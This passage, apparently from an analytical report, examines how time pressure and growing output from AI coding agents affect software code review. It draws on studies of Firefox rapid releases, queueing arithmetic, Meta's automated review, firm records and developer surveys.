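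The model also leaves out effort. In the model, developers never cut quality when they have enough time, but skipping an hour of reading is tempting even on a comfortable schedule. Developers could therefore also take easy shortcuts on tasks with realistic deadlines, where the model predicts none.

However, AI can also speed up work done without shortcuts and make some impossible deadlines realistic. This benefit lasts only if managers don't shorten the deadlines. If they do so to match the pace of developers who accept code unread, anyone who reads it carefully will be late.

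Shape of Code suggests regular code review to catch a lone developer's shortcuts, which would make them riskier to take. This works only if the reviewer doesn't take shortcuts too, and she faces much the same choice as the developer, since her colleagues notice a late review but not a careless one.

### Who decides to skip a step

In Austin's model, developers cut quality in secret. *Omission of Quality Software Development Practices*, a systematic review that began with 4,838 publications, found few studies of why software professionals deliberately skip recommended practices. Those studies mostly explain the omissions as a decision by the organisation, which weighs quality assurance against limited resources or market pressure. If that is right, making it easier to admit a delay will not help much, because managers already know about the missing step and have accepted it.

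Both explanations can be true. Managers may openly reduce the amount of testing while developers quietly skim the code reviews that remain. The evidence may also favour the organisational explanation because organisational decisions leave plans and budgets for researchers to study, while private shortcuts leave almost no record. The review calls for more research on the psychology of skipping steps.

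### Firefox moves to six-week releases

In 2011, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, went from releasing a major version about once a year to releasing one every six weeks, starting with Firefox 5. Mozilla said at the time that small, frequent releases improve quality. Critics expected quality to fall because testers would have less time.

*Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared Firefox versions from before and after the switch to rapid releases. It found no significant difference in the number of crashes per day or in the number of crash-related bugs reported per day after release. When the newer versions crashed, however, they had typically been running for six minutes, compared with eleven for the older ones. The median time to fix a bug after release fell from 16 days to six, but developers fixed a smaller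 share of the bugs. They fixed at least half of the bugs in almost all the older versions, but in none of the newer ones. A Mozilla engineer explained that the harder bugs now got pushed to later releases.

The researchers did not measure time pressure, so this should not be read as a test of it. Releases came six weeks apart, but each version still spent at least 18 weeks in development and testing. Developers had less reason to rush a feature that wasn't ready, because it could go into the next release instead of waiting up to a year, as could happen under the old schedule. The switch may have relieved pressure on developers while increasing it on testers. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that such soft deadlines reduce or even remove the effects of time pressure.

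Other changes at Mozilla complicate the comparison. One engineer thought that big projects around Firefox 4, unrelated to the new schedule, probably explained why crashes came sooner. The newer versions had also existed for less time, so the slowest fixes may not yet be in the data, which would make fixing look faster and less complete than it was. A count of bugs linked to crashes also leaves out security holes that never crash the browser.

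A quick fix doesn't necessarily reach users quickly. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes a comparison of 72,114 Firefox issue reports in which developers fixed issues faster after the switch to rapid releases but took longer to include the fixes in a release. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on Integration Delay*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) found that the backlog had priority under traditional releases, while issues addressed in the current cycle had priority under rapid releases.

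#### What happened to testing

*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, examined 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests between 2006 and 2012. After Firefox switched to rapid releases, the median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127, but the tests covered much less. Testers ran almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4, about 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. A quality engineer at Mozilla said that to survive the time constraints they had "cut the fat" and focused on the areas most likely to fail, with less attention to older features. He considered the narrower focus a strength.

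The number of testers recorded in the system also fell, from 6,010 for the traditional releases to 105 for the rapid ones. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to keep up. The engineer said that it had become harder to build a large community of volunteers, so some problems were found only after release.

After the switch, testing also moved closer to the release date. The average test took place with 20% of the release cycle left, down from 36%. The researchers read this as a possible sign of deadline pressure, but the engineer didn't confirm it and thought deadlines had always driven testing.

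Mäntylä and colleagues checked whether shorter cycles or the project's natural development over time could explain the changes. After this adjustment, the rise in daily test runs disappeared, but the declines in the number of different tests and testers remained, as did the later timing. Automation could still explain part of the narrower coverage, because Mozilla automated many tests during the switch, and some of those no longer appeared in the data. The missing manual tests therefore include both tests that Mozilla automated and tests that people stopped running, and the records cannot fully separate the two.

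A fast release schedule can also create emergencies. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) cites a study of the 50 most popular games on the Steam online store, in which games with rapid releases had a higher proportion of urgent patches. Developers may be under more time pressure when they write an urgent patch than at any planned release, so an average over a whole release cycle could miss the times when pressure is highest.

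### Thin reviews and later defects

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, studied what happens to code that gets little review in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They found that software quality was significantly linked to review coverage (the share of changes that somebody reviewed), participation (how involved the reviewers were) and expertise (how well the reviewers knew that part of the software).

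The researchers had earlier estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. A team rushing to meet a deadline that approves every change without comment has perfect coverage but almost no participation. A company that tracks only whether each change was approved would not notice the problem.

The researchers did not measure time pressure, and the link doesn't prove that thin reviews caused the defects. If nobody knows a component well, reviewers may neglect it and developers may make more mistakes in it. A deadline could also rush both the developer and the reviewer, so that some of the extra defects come from careless coding. Even so, the result gives some reason to worry about deadlines that reduce reviewers' involvement.

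No field study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure deadlines directly and relate them to the defects reviewers miss, whether in AI-generated code or any other code. A company could run one without collecting much new data. For each task, it would need the team's estimate, the agreed date, a note of whether a coding agent wrote the code, the reviewers' comments and any defects users later reported.

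## How faster code production shortens the time for each review

Coding agents can leave reviewers short of time even without a deadline, because they add to the code that reviewers have to read. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so companies' own records are a better guide to the size of the problem.

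### Why waits grow so steeply

Utilisation is the amount of review work that arrives divided by the review time available:

utilisation = (pull requests × minutes each one needs) ÷ minutes available

For example, a team of six reviewers who can each spare 90 minutes a day has 540 minutes for review. If 20 pull requests arrive each day and each needs 24 minutes, the work takes 480 minutes and utilisation is 480 ÷ 540, or about 0.89. The team has an hour to spare each day, so its manager might think it could easily take on a little more.

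But pull requests don't arrive evenly. Five might come in on Monday and none on Tuesday, and a reviewer can't use Tuesday's free time to clear Monday's queue on Monday. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for how long a pull request waits before its review begins:

average wait = minutes per review × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random, that some take much longer to review than others, and that each has to wait for a particular reviewer. As utilisation approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula to the team of six, with the work split equally. Each reviewer has 90 minutes a day for reviews, so a wait of 180 minutes of review time lasts two working days.

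| Pull requests a day | Utilisation | Average wait (minutes of review time) | Average wait (working days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 19 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 48 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 96 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 192 | 2.1 |
| 21 | 0.93 | 336 | 3.7 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 1,056 | 11.7 |

A 10% rise in pull requests, from 20 a day to 22, lengthens the average wait from about two days to almost twelve.

Waits are much shorter if any of the six reviewers can review any pull request. At 20 pull requests a day, the average wait falls from 192 minutes of review time to about 26. It still rises steeply with volume, reaching about 169 minutes at 22 a day, and a team can only share reviews this way if several people know each part of the code. Real reviewers also stay late when the queue is long or review easy changes first, so the table shows the general pattern and is not a forecast.

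### When more work arrives than the team can do

Now suppose that coding agents raise the number of pull requests to 30 a day. At the old pace of 24 minutes each, reviewing them would take 720 minutes a day, but the team still has only 540 minutes available, so utilisation is 1.33. The formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a stable length. The team can review 22.5 pull requests a day at that pace, so the backlog grows by 7.5 a day and reaches 150 after 20 working days. To keep up, the reviewers can spend at most 540 ÷ 30 = 18 minutes on each pull request.

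Agents may also make each pull request larger. If the old ones had 80 lines, a reviewer with 24 minutes had 18 seconds for each line. If the new ones are 50% larger, she has 18 minutes for 120 lines, or nine seconds for each line. The time for each line halves, although the number of pull requests rises by only half. Reviewing everything at the old pace would take 1,080 minutes a day, twice what the team has, equivalent to a schedule compression of 0.5.

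The team can respond in several ways, and most of them leave some trace in a company's records.

| Response | What happens in the example | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Longer waits | The backlog grows by 15 pull requests a day | More time between submission and approval |
| More review hours | Each reviewer spends 180 minutes a day instead of 90 | A larger share of working time spent on review |
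| Fewer submissions | The team accepts 15 pull requests a day | More code written, but few extra pull requests |
| Shallower review | Each pull request gets 18 minutes instead of the 36 it needs | Fewer comments for the amount of code, and perhaps more defects later |
| No review | 15 pull requests get a full review and 15 get none | Changes merged without a reviewer's approval |

Longer waits only postpone the problem, because the backlog keeps growing until the team also does something else. Extra hours cost money and fewer submissions slow development, but every line is still checked as well as before. More code leads to worse review if the team reads less carefully or stops reading some changes. Less careful reading is the hardest response to find in the records.

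### Code volume at Meta

Code production has grown faster at Meta than on the team in the example. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to coding agents. The changes that people merged also contained 105.9% more lines on average.

Together, these figures suggest that each developer was producing about three times as much code (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). If people had kept reading all of it in the same number of hours, they would have had about a third as much time for each line. This estimate is rough because the size figure excludes changes that Meta's automated systems merged. A change with twice as many lines also may not take twice as long to review, especially if an agent has added many routine tests.

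Over the same year, the share of changes reviewers dealt with within 24 hours fell, and thousands of changes were waiting for review in some of Meta's large groups. These data can show longer waits, but not whether reviewers worked longer hours or read less carefully. A growing backlog could even mean that reviewers refused to rush.

Meta has also stopped requiring human review for some changes. Its RADAR system estimates how risky a change is and has an AI model read it. Changes that pass every check can merge without human review, though people review some of them afterwards. RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

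Those are good results, but RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, which should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how the same changes would have done with a human reviewer, though it does suggest that Meta is fairly good at identifying safe changes.

This could leave more time for the changes that people still review. If a system like RADAR handled ten of the 30 daily pull requests in the example, reviewers would have 27 minutes instead of 18 for each of the other 20. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the changes that are safe to automate are often the quickest to read. Meta also caps individual automated jobs at between 10 and 2,000 submitted changes a day.

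### Code written and software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It mostly compares developers who had started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. It covers three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write code under the developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which complete a task by themselves. The table gives the paper's estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using a tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request may contain several commits.

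| Weekly output | Increase from autocomplete | Increase from interactive agents | All three tools, as a multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 10% | 20% | 1.3 |

Most of the extra code doesn't lead to more software releases. Developers who used all three kinds of tool changed 17 times as many lines but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Line counts exaggerate the gap because agents tend to write longer code for the same job, but commits also grew much more than releases. Developers who are about to get busy may be more likely to try a new tool, which could inflate all these figures. To check this, the researchers looked at people who bought a GitHub subscription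 without AI features and found no lasting rise in their commits.

#### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. The elasticity of substitution describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra effort to go with it, like a left shoe without a right one. Well above 1, more code can largely make up for a shortage of reviewing. The estimate is 0.25, which is much closer to the case where extra code is worthless without extra effort.

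With that elasticity, the model gives the growth in output at the next stage as

growth = [θ ÷ A³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where A is the growth in the amount of code, so A = 2 means that it has doubled. θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the amount of code rises by 1% from its starting level. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply couldn't raise it further. Once people are the bottleneck, faster coding adds almost nothing.

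The researchers obtained the 0.25 figure by fitting their model to the pattern across all the stages, including deciding what to build and when to release it, so it is not a measurement of code review. The model also assumes that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, which excludes the possibility that a hurried team will merge code nobody has read.

The GitHub data can show that extra code isn't reaching users, which is consistent with both longer waits and fewer submissions. The data don't include how many hours people spent reviewing or how carefully they read, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't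 found them yet.

### What happened to review at 655 firms

The best evidence comes from records of code reviews. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. The comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the date of adoption depended largely on how long each firm took over steps such as legal approval and trial runs.

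The November 2026 version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these results for the period after a firm adopted coding agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
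| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Tasks finished | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Firms thus let code wait longer for review and spent more hours reviewing it. They don't seem to have hired many people to do this. The August version of the paper found no effect on total employment and ruled out all but small declines, so the extra hours probably came from engineers who would otherwise have been writing code.

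In the worked example, the review time for each line halved. At these firms, it appears to have hardly changed on average, because the amount of code rose by 44% and the labour spent reviewing it rose by an estimated 43.4%. Pull requests were also only about 6% larger (1.44 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06), whereas changes at Meta had doubled in size. However, an average across 655 firms can hide some where the time for each line fell sharply.

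#### Whether quality fell

Reviewers did not become less demanding, at least by the measures in these records. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision after agents came into use. A French summary, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports that requests for revision nearly doubled and review times rose by 49%. If reviewers had mostly been approving changes without reading them, requests for revision should have fallen.

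The reasons for the increase are less clear. Agents may submit worse code, so a reviewer who applies the same standards sends more of it back. Firms may also have raised their standards. One engineer the researchers interviewed said that AI-generated code had caused outages at their company, which now required a senior engineer to approve all such code. A rule like that would lengthen waits even if the number of pull requests stayed the same.

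Bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly, and the estimated change was slightly negative. If each developer was also submitting 35.7% more pull requests, bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter. After seeing these results, Woodruff withdrew his claim from earlier that week that most teams approve a flood of AI-generated code without proper review. He now describes review as a safeguard working under a heavy load. Jellyfish says an earlier, smaller version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also found no sign of worse code.

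This is evidence against the idea that more code automatically leads to worse review. But a bug is counted only if somebody notices and reports it, and a security hole can stay hidden for years. The study has no data on production outages. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay to track their engineering work are more disciplined than most. A change merged without approval has no time to approval, so a firm's review times could look healthy even if it had stopped reviewing some of its code.

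#### Other data on waiting times

Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* found that cycle times fell while the number of pull requests rose, in industry data from more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Waits for a reviewer may still have grown longer, because cycle time often includes the time spent writing the code. The benchmark also tracks trends over 13 weeks and doesn't compare firms that adopted agents with those that didn't.

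Figures from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams, fit better with a growing backlog. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. Daily activity on code that teams had not yet merged had risen by 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering software any faster. The success rate of runs on merged code had recovered from a five-year low, so here too, more code did not coincide with worse results on the available measure.

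### Why it is hard to add reviewers

In Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. The typical team therefore works more like six separate queues than one shared queue, which implies long waits. A new colleague can't take over many reviews until she has learned the code, and someone who knows it has to find time to teach her.

AI review tools haven't removed the bottleneck so far. By the November version of the paper, 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing. In the survey for *Level Up!*, developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests.

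Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, their model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The forecast depends heavily on its assumptions, but it gives managers a reason to want faster reviews. Woodruff worries that some managers will speed up reviews by approving more changes automatically or by setting targets for how quickly pull requests merge. These measures would shorten the time to approval, but so would better tools or smaller changes, and it could take months to discover which had caused the drop.

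## How developers review AI-generated code in practice

Company records can show how long a pull request waited and how many comments it received, but not whether the reviewer read it closely or skimmed it. To learn more about how reviewers read code, researchers have questioned them, counted comments on public projects and tested how they react when they learn that an author used AI.

### Feeling rushed and falling short

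Newman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They chose their 24 interviewees mostly from the people with the heaviest review loads. For the survey, they emailed 28,130 people at the same company who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 (9%) gave usable answers in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, well above the median that Sadowski and colleagues found at Google, although the two samples aren't directly comparable.

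Respondents said how often they ran into various problems. Those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding also said whether each problem had become more or less common since then.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
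| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| A change I wanted to review merged without my review | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The trend is statistically clear in every row except the last.

Only 242 to 317 people answered each question about change, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is too small to explain the gap between the 42% who felt more pressure and the 13% who felt less. A more serious concern is that 91% of the people invited did not take part, and those frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. But respondents also tended to report some improvements, saying that descriptions lacking context and authors who ignored review comments had become rarer.

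Interviewees described pressure from authors and managers. One said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that leaders assume AI can finish a job in 40 minutes and don't allow time to review the result. Reviewers also put pressure on themselves because they know a colleague can't continue until they approve the change.

Newman and colleagues don't report whether the people who felt more rushed were also the ones whose reviews fell short. Larger pull requests or fatigue could have made reviews less thorough without any added pressure. Among respondents, 56% found review more mentally draining than before, while 24% disagreed.

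### A higher standard for AI-generated code

The survey asked whether people had reviewed as thoroughly as they *wanted* to. If reviewers now think the code needs more checking, they can fall short of that more often even while reading as carefully as before.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers want to check AI-generated code more than code written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of these practitioners, 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving AI-generated code, and 11.3% said they needed less.

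The developers also wanted different evidence for AI-generated code. For code written by a person, 41.0% said tests of the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, and 28.5% said reasoning through the critical cases themselves did. For AI-generated code, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. Such reasoning is problem solving, which the earlier experiments suggest people can't easily speed up.

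In one question closely related to time pressure, Rahman and colleagues asked what reviewers typically do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time.

| Typical response | Code written by a person | AI-generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
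| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

It is encouraging that few people say they would let unverified AI-generated code through, but blocking a change is easier on a questionnaire than at work, where its author is waiting. Both columns also cover only situations where time is short, so comparing them can't show how reviewers would act with more time.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, covers what happens before a review starts. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-generated ones became common. Many protect their time by being selective. About two thirds (66.5%) want an AI-generated pull request to pass its tests before they look at it, and 64.9% are more likely to postpone or skip one with a vague description. Half said the same about a very large change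 that the author hadn't split up. Only 13.4% said they review AI-generated pull requests last as a rule.

Respondents were also less willing to trust AI-generated code without further explanation. When a change passes its tests and is meant to tidy the code without altering what it does, 52.3% would probably accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 19.7% if AI had. The true effect of authorship may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and referred to additional explanation from a human.

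Postponing unclear changes would lengthen waits, as Chen and Stratton found in company records, without making any individual review worse. However, both papers by Rahman and colleagues rely on self-reports from the same 239 people, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

### What happens when reviewers see an AI label

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers distrust AI-generated code and so judge the same code more harshly when they know AI helped to write it. Each of 447 software engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code, then rated the code and its author. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the author had used AI or had not, and whether the author's job title was junior or very senior.

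The AI label made no detectable difference to the ratings or the number of comments. The experiment was large enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company, where the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Engineers did rate identical code as lower in quality and less secure when the job title suggested a junior author, but they didn't leave more comments on it.

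This seems to conflict with the distrust that practitioners reported to Rahman and colleagues. One explanation is that the code at Microsoft was labeled as a named engineer's work *assisted* by AI, while the survey was about code that AI had mostly written. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) also used AI to write code themselves. Some may have missed the label; the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed it. People may also be less strict in practice than they claim to be.

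The complexity of a code change may affect review more than whether the change is labelled as human or AI work. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If coding agents make pull requests larger and harder to follow, reviewers could miss more mistakes, however suspicious they are.

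Butler and colleagues chose three pieces of code with known bugs but did not measure how many defects the engineers found. Comments were optional at first, but some participants left none even on the faulty code, so the researchers began requiring at least one. The participants had no deadline and no product depended on their reviews, so superficial review can happen without time pressure.

### How well reviewers understand what they approve

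The LeadDev survey that Kerner reports also asked how deeply people understand AI-generated code. Its sponsor, the AI review vendor CodeRabbit, benefits if human review looks inadequate.

Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, but many reviewers don't fully understand the code. When asked about their reviews, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

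Reviewers probably never understood every detail of their colleagues' code, but they could usually ask about a change that puzzled them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said that code authors had become less able to explain their changes, while 26% said the opposite. One interviewee described asking an author why he had done something a certain way. The author answered that AI had done it and he had left it like that. In such cases, the reviewer has to work out the reason alone and may not have time to do so.

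In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Many organisations also cannot tell whether hurried reviews are doing harm. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects, and 24% said it tracks no measures of code review.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests on GitHub

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests in public GitHub projects starred by at least 100 users. They found that 61% of the pull requests submitted by coding agents had no recorded review.

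The researchers also compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects where their dataset had both, and this comparison gives less reason to conclude that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny. The table gives shares of all pull requests, calculated from the published counts.

| Recorded review | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
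| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and human reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Human reviewers only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| *Any human reviewer* | *15.9%* | *30.1%* | *30.8%* |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the shared projects, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get a review than people's. The high overall share of unreviewed agent pull requests comes from the remaining projects, where 74% got no review. Many of these projects may have only one developer, who directs an agent and has no colleague to ask for a review, though the study didn't check this.

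People took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. However, reviews by people alone were almost three times as common when a person had submitted the code. On agents' pull requests, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI system, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 pull requests written by agents and 74 per 100 written by people. They took part just as often on the agents' pull requests but made roughly 40% fewer comments about the code.

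This doesn't necessarily mean they read it less carefully. Someone who tells an agent to fix a particular line may have found the mistake by reading closely, yet Duma and colleagues would count the comment as an instruction, while they would count a quick "looks good to me" as human review. Their classification agreed with a manual check on 96.5% of 800 comments, but its rules don't separate careful from careless reading.

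The researchers counted an approval without a comment as no review. This limits what their results can show about time pressure, because a hurried reviewer and a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong would both be likely to approve without commenting. The researchers also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and agents may have received simpler tasks.

### Fast merges and long discussions

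*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort*, a study described in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026), covered 33,707 pull requests from AI agents. About 28% merged almost instantly. The agents did well on small, clearly defined changes but often abandoned the work when a reviewer gave more subjective feedback.

An instant merge leaves no time for a second person to read the code. That may be acceptable for a spelling correction, and a developer who directs an agent may have read the code before submitting it. Osmani gives no comparable figure for people's pull requests, so the 28% doesn't show that agents' code is merged faster.

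Other evidence suggests that AI-generated code takes longer to review. Rahman and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments and replies with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

The two findings are compatible. Simple changes can merge without discussion while harder ones go through more rounds of review than before, and a study of conversations leaves out the changes that nobody discussed. An average review time could then look normal even though reviewers spent almost no time on some changes and too much on others. The extra rounds could reflect a more demanding reviewer or an agent that keeps failing to do what she asked.

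### Merges without review inside companies

Public projects may not reflect how companies review code, since companies usually have rules about who must approve a change. The best-known company figure comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review. Faros sells a platform for tracking engineering teams' work, so it has a commercial interest in findings that make companies want to measure more.

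The 31.3% is a relative increase, so if 10% of a team's pull requests used to merge without review, about 13% would do so now. It is unclear whether Faros means the number of such merges or their share of the total. Developers merged 16.2% more pull requests overall, so if the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges, their share rose by about 13% (1.313 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.13), or from 10% to 11.3% in the example.

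Faros compared the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. There was no comparison group, so the result includes the effect of anything else that changed between those quarters, such as staff cuts or a new review policy. The report also leaves out measures that had no statistically significant link with AI use, which may make the overall picture look more dramatic than it would with them included.

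Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that median review time rose by 441.5%, to more than five times the old level, and Faros' main report says bugs per developer rose by 54%. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found that active reviews took 58.5% longer and bug reports didn't change significantly. The two studies measured different companies and defined AI use differently. Chen and Stratton's figures deserve more weight because their comparison with firms that hadn't yet adopted agents is better suited to separating the effect of AI from other changes.

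Osmani thinks unreviewed merges increased without anyone choosing it, because reviewers could not keep up. That is plausible for some teams, but merge records don't show why changes went unreviewed. Some companies may have chosen to drop human review for low-risk changes, as Meta did. In Newman and colleagues' survey of one company, respondents did not report a clear increase in changes being merged before they could review them. They seem to have had more trouble with hurried reviews than with missing ones.

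### Whether AI helps reviewers keep up

In that survey, 82% of developers had used AI to review code, and most of those used it for at least half their reviews. Even so, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the number and pace of reviews since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier.

Newman and colleagues measured whether and how often developers used AI for review or saw AI-generated comments on the changes they reviewed. They found no sign on any of these four measures that AI review made keeping up easier. Developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

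This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because developers with more code to review have more reason to use AI. If AI halved the work of someone with 40 pull requests a week, she might report the same difficulty as someone with 20 who didn't use it, and the comparison would not show the benefit. Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

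A tool can speed up each review while the number of reviews grows even faster, and a manager who sees them getting quicker may expect more reviews.

### The remedies reviewers prefer

Developers also told Newman and colleagues which remedies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column below is a rough calculation of how many of those who had used or seen a remedy ranked it in their top two.

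| Remedy | Used or seen | Chosen as one of the two most helpful | Share of those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Changes must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% | 37% |
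| Limits on the size of a change | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% | 14% |

The two most popular remedies move work from the reviewer back to the author. That makes sense if the author can do it faster. An author who knows why she asked for a change can explain it in a minute, while a reviewer might spend half an hour guessing. The remedies save less time if the author accepted an agent's code without reading it and now has to study it. She may also be under the same pressure as the reviewer, and could ask the agent to write the explanation.

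A remedy's popularity partly reflects how many respondents had seen it. Few had seen training sessions, but most of those who had ranked them highly. The last column can also overstate a remedy's popularity, because a respondent who had seen only two remedies would have to pick both. These figures don't measure whether a remedy led reviewers to find more defects.

Surprisingly few people favoured more staff or hours, given how many felt rushed, perhaps because new reviewers have to learn the code first. Among individual habits, giving review more time and being selective about what to read within a pull request tied as the most helpful. Of the respondents, 57% had become more selective, while 34% had given review more time. At least some of the shallower reading is therefore a deliberate choice about where to look, and how much harm it does depends on how well reviewers choose.

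### What a release date could change

None of these studies varied a deadline or compared reviews just before a release with reviews at other times. The pressure developers described comes mainly from a queue that never empties. Pressure from a release date is shorter and probably more intense, and volunteer-run public projects may have no fixed release date.

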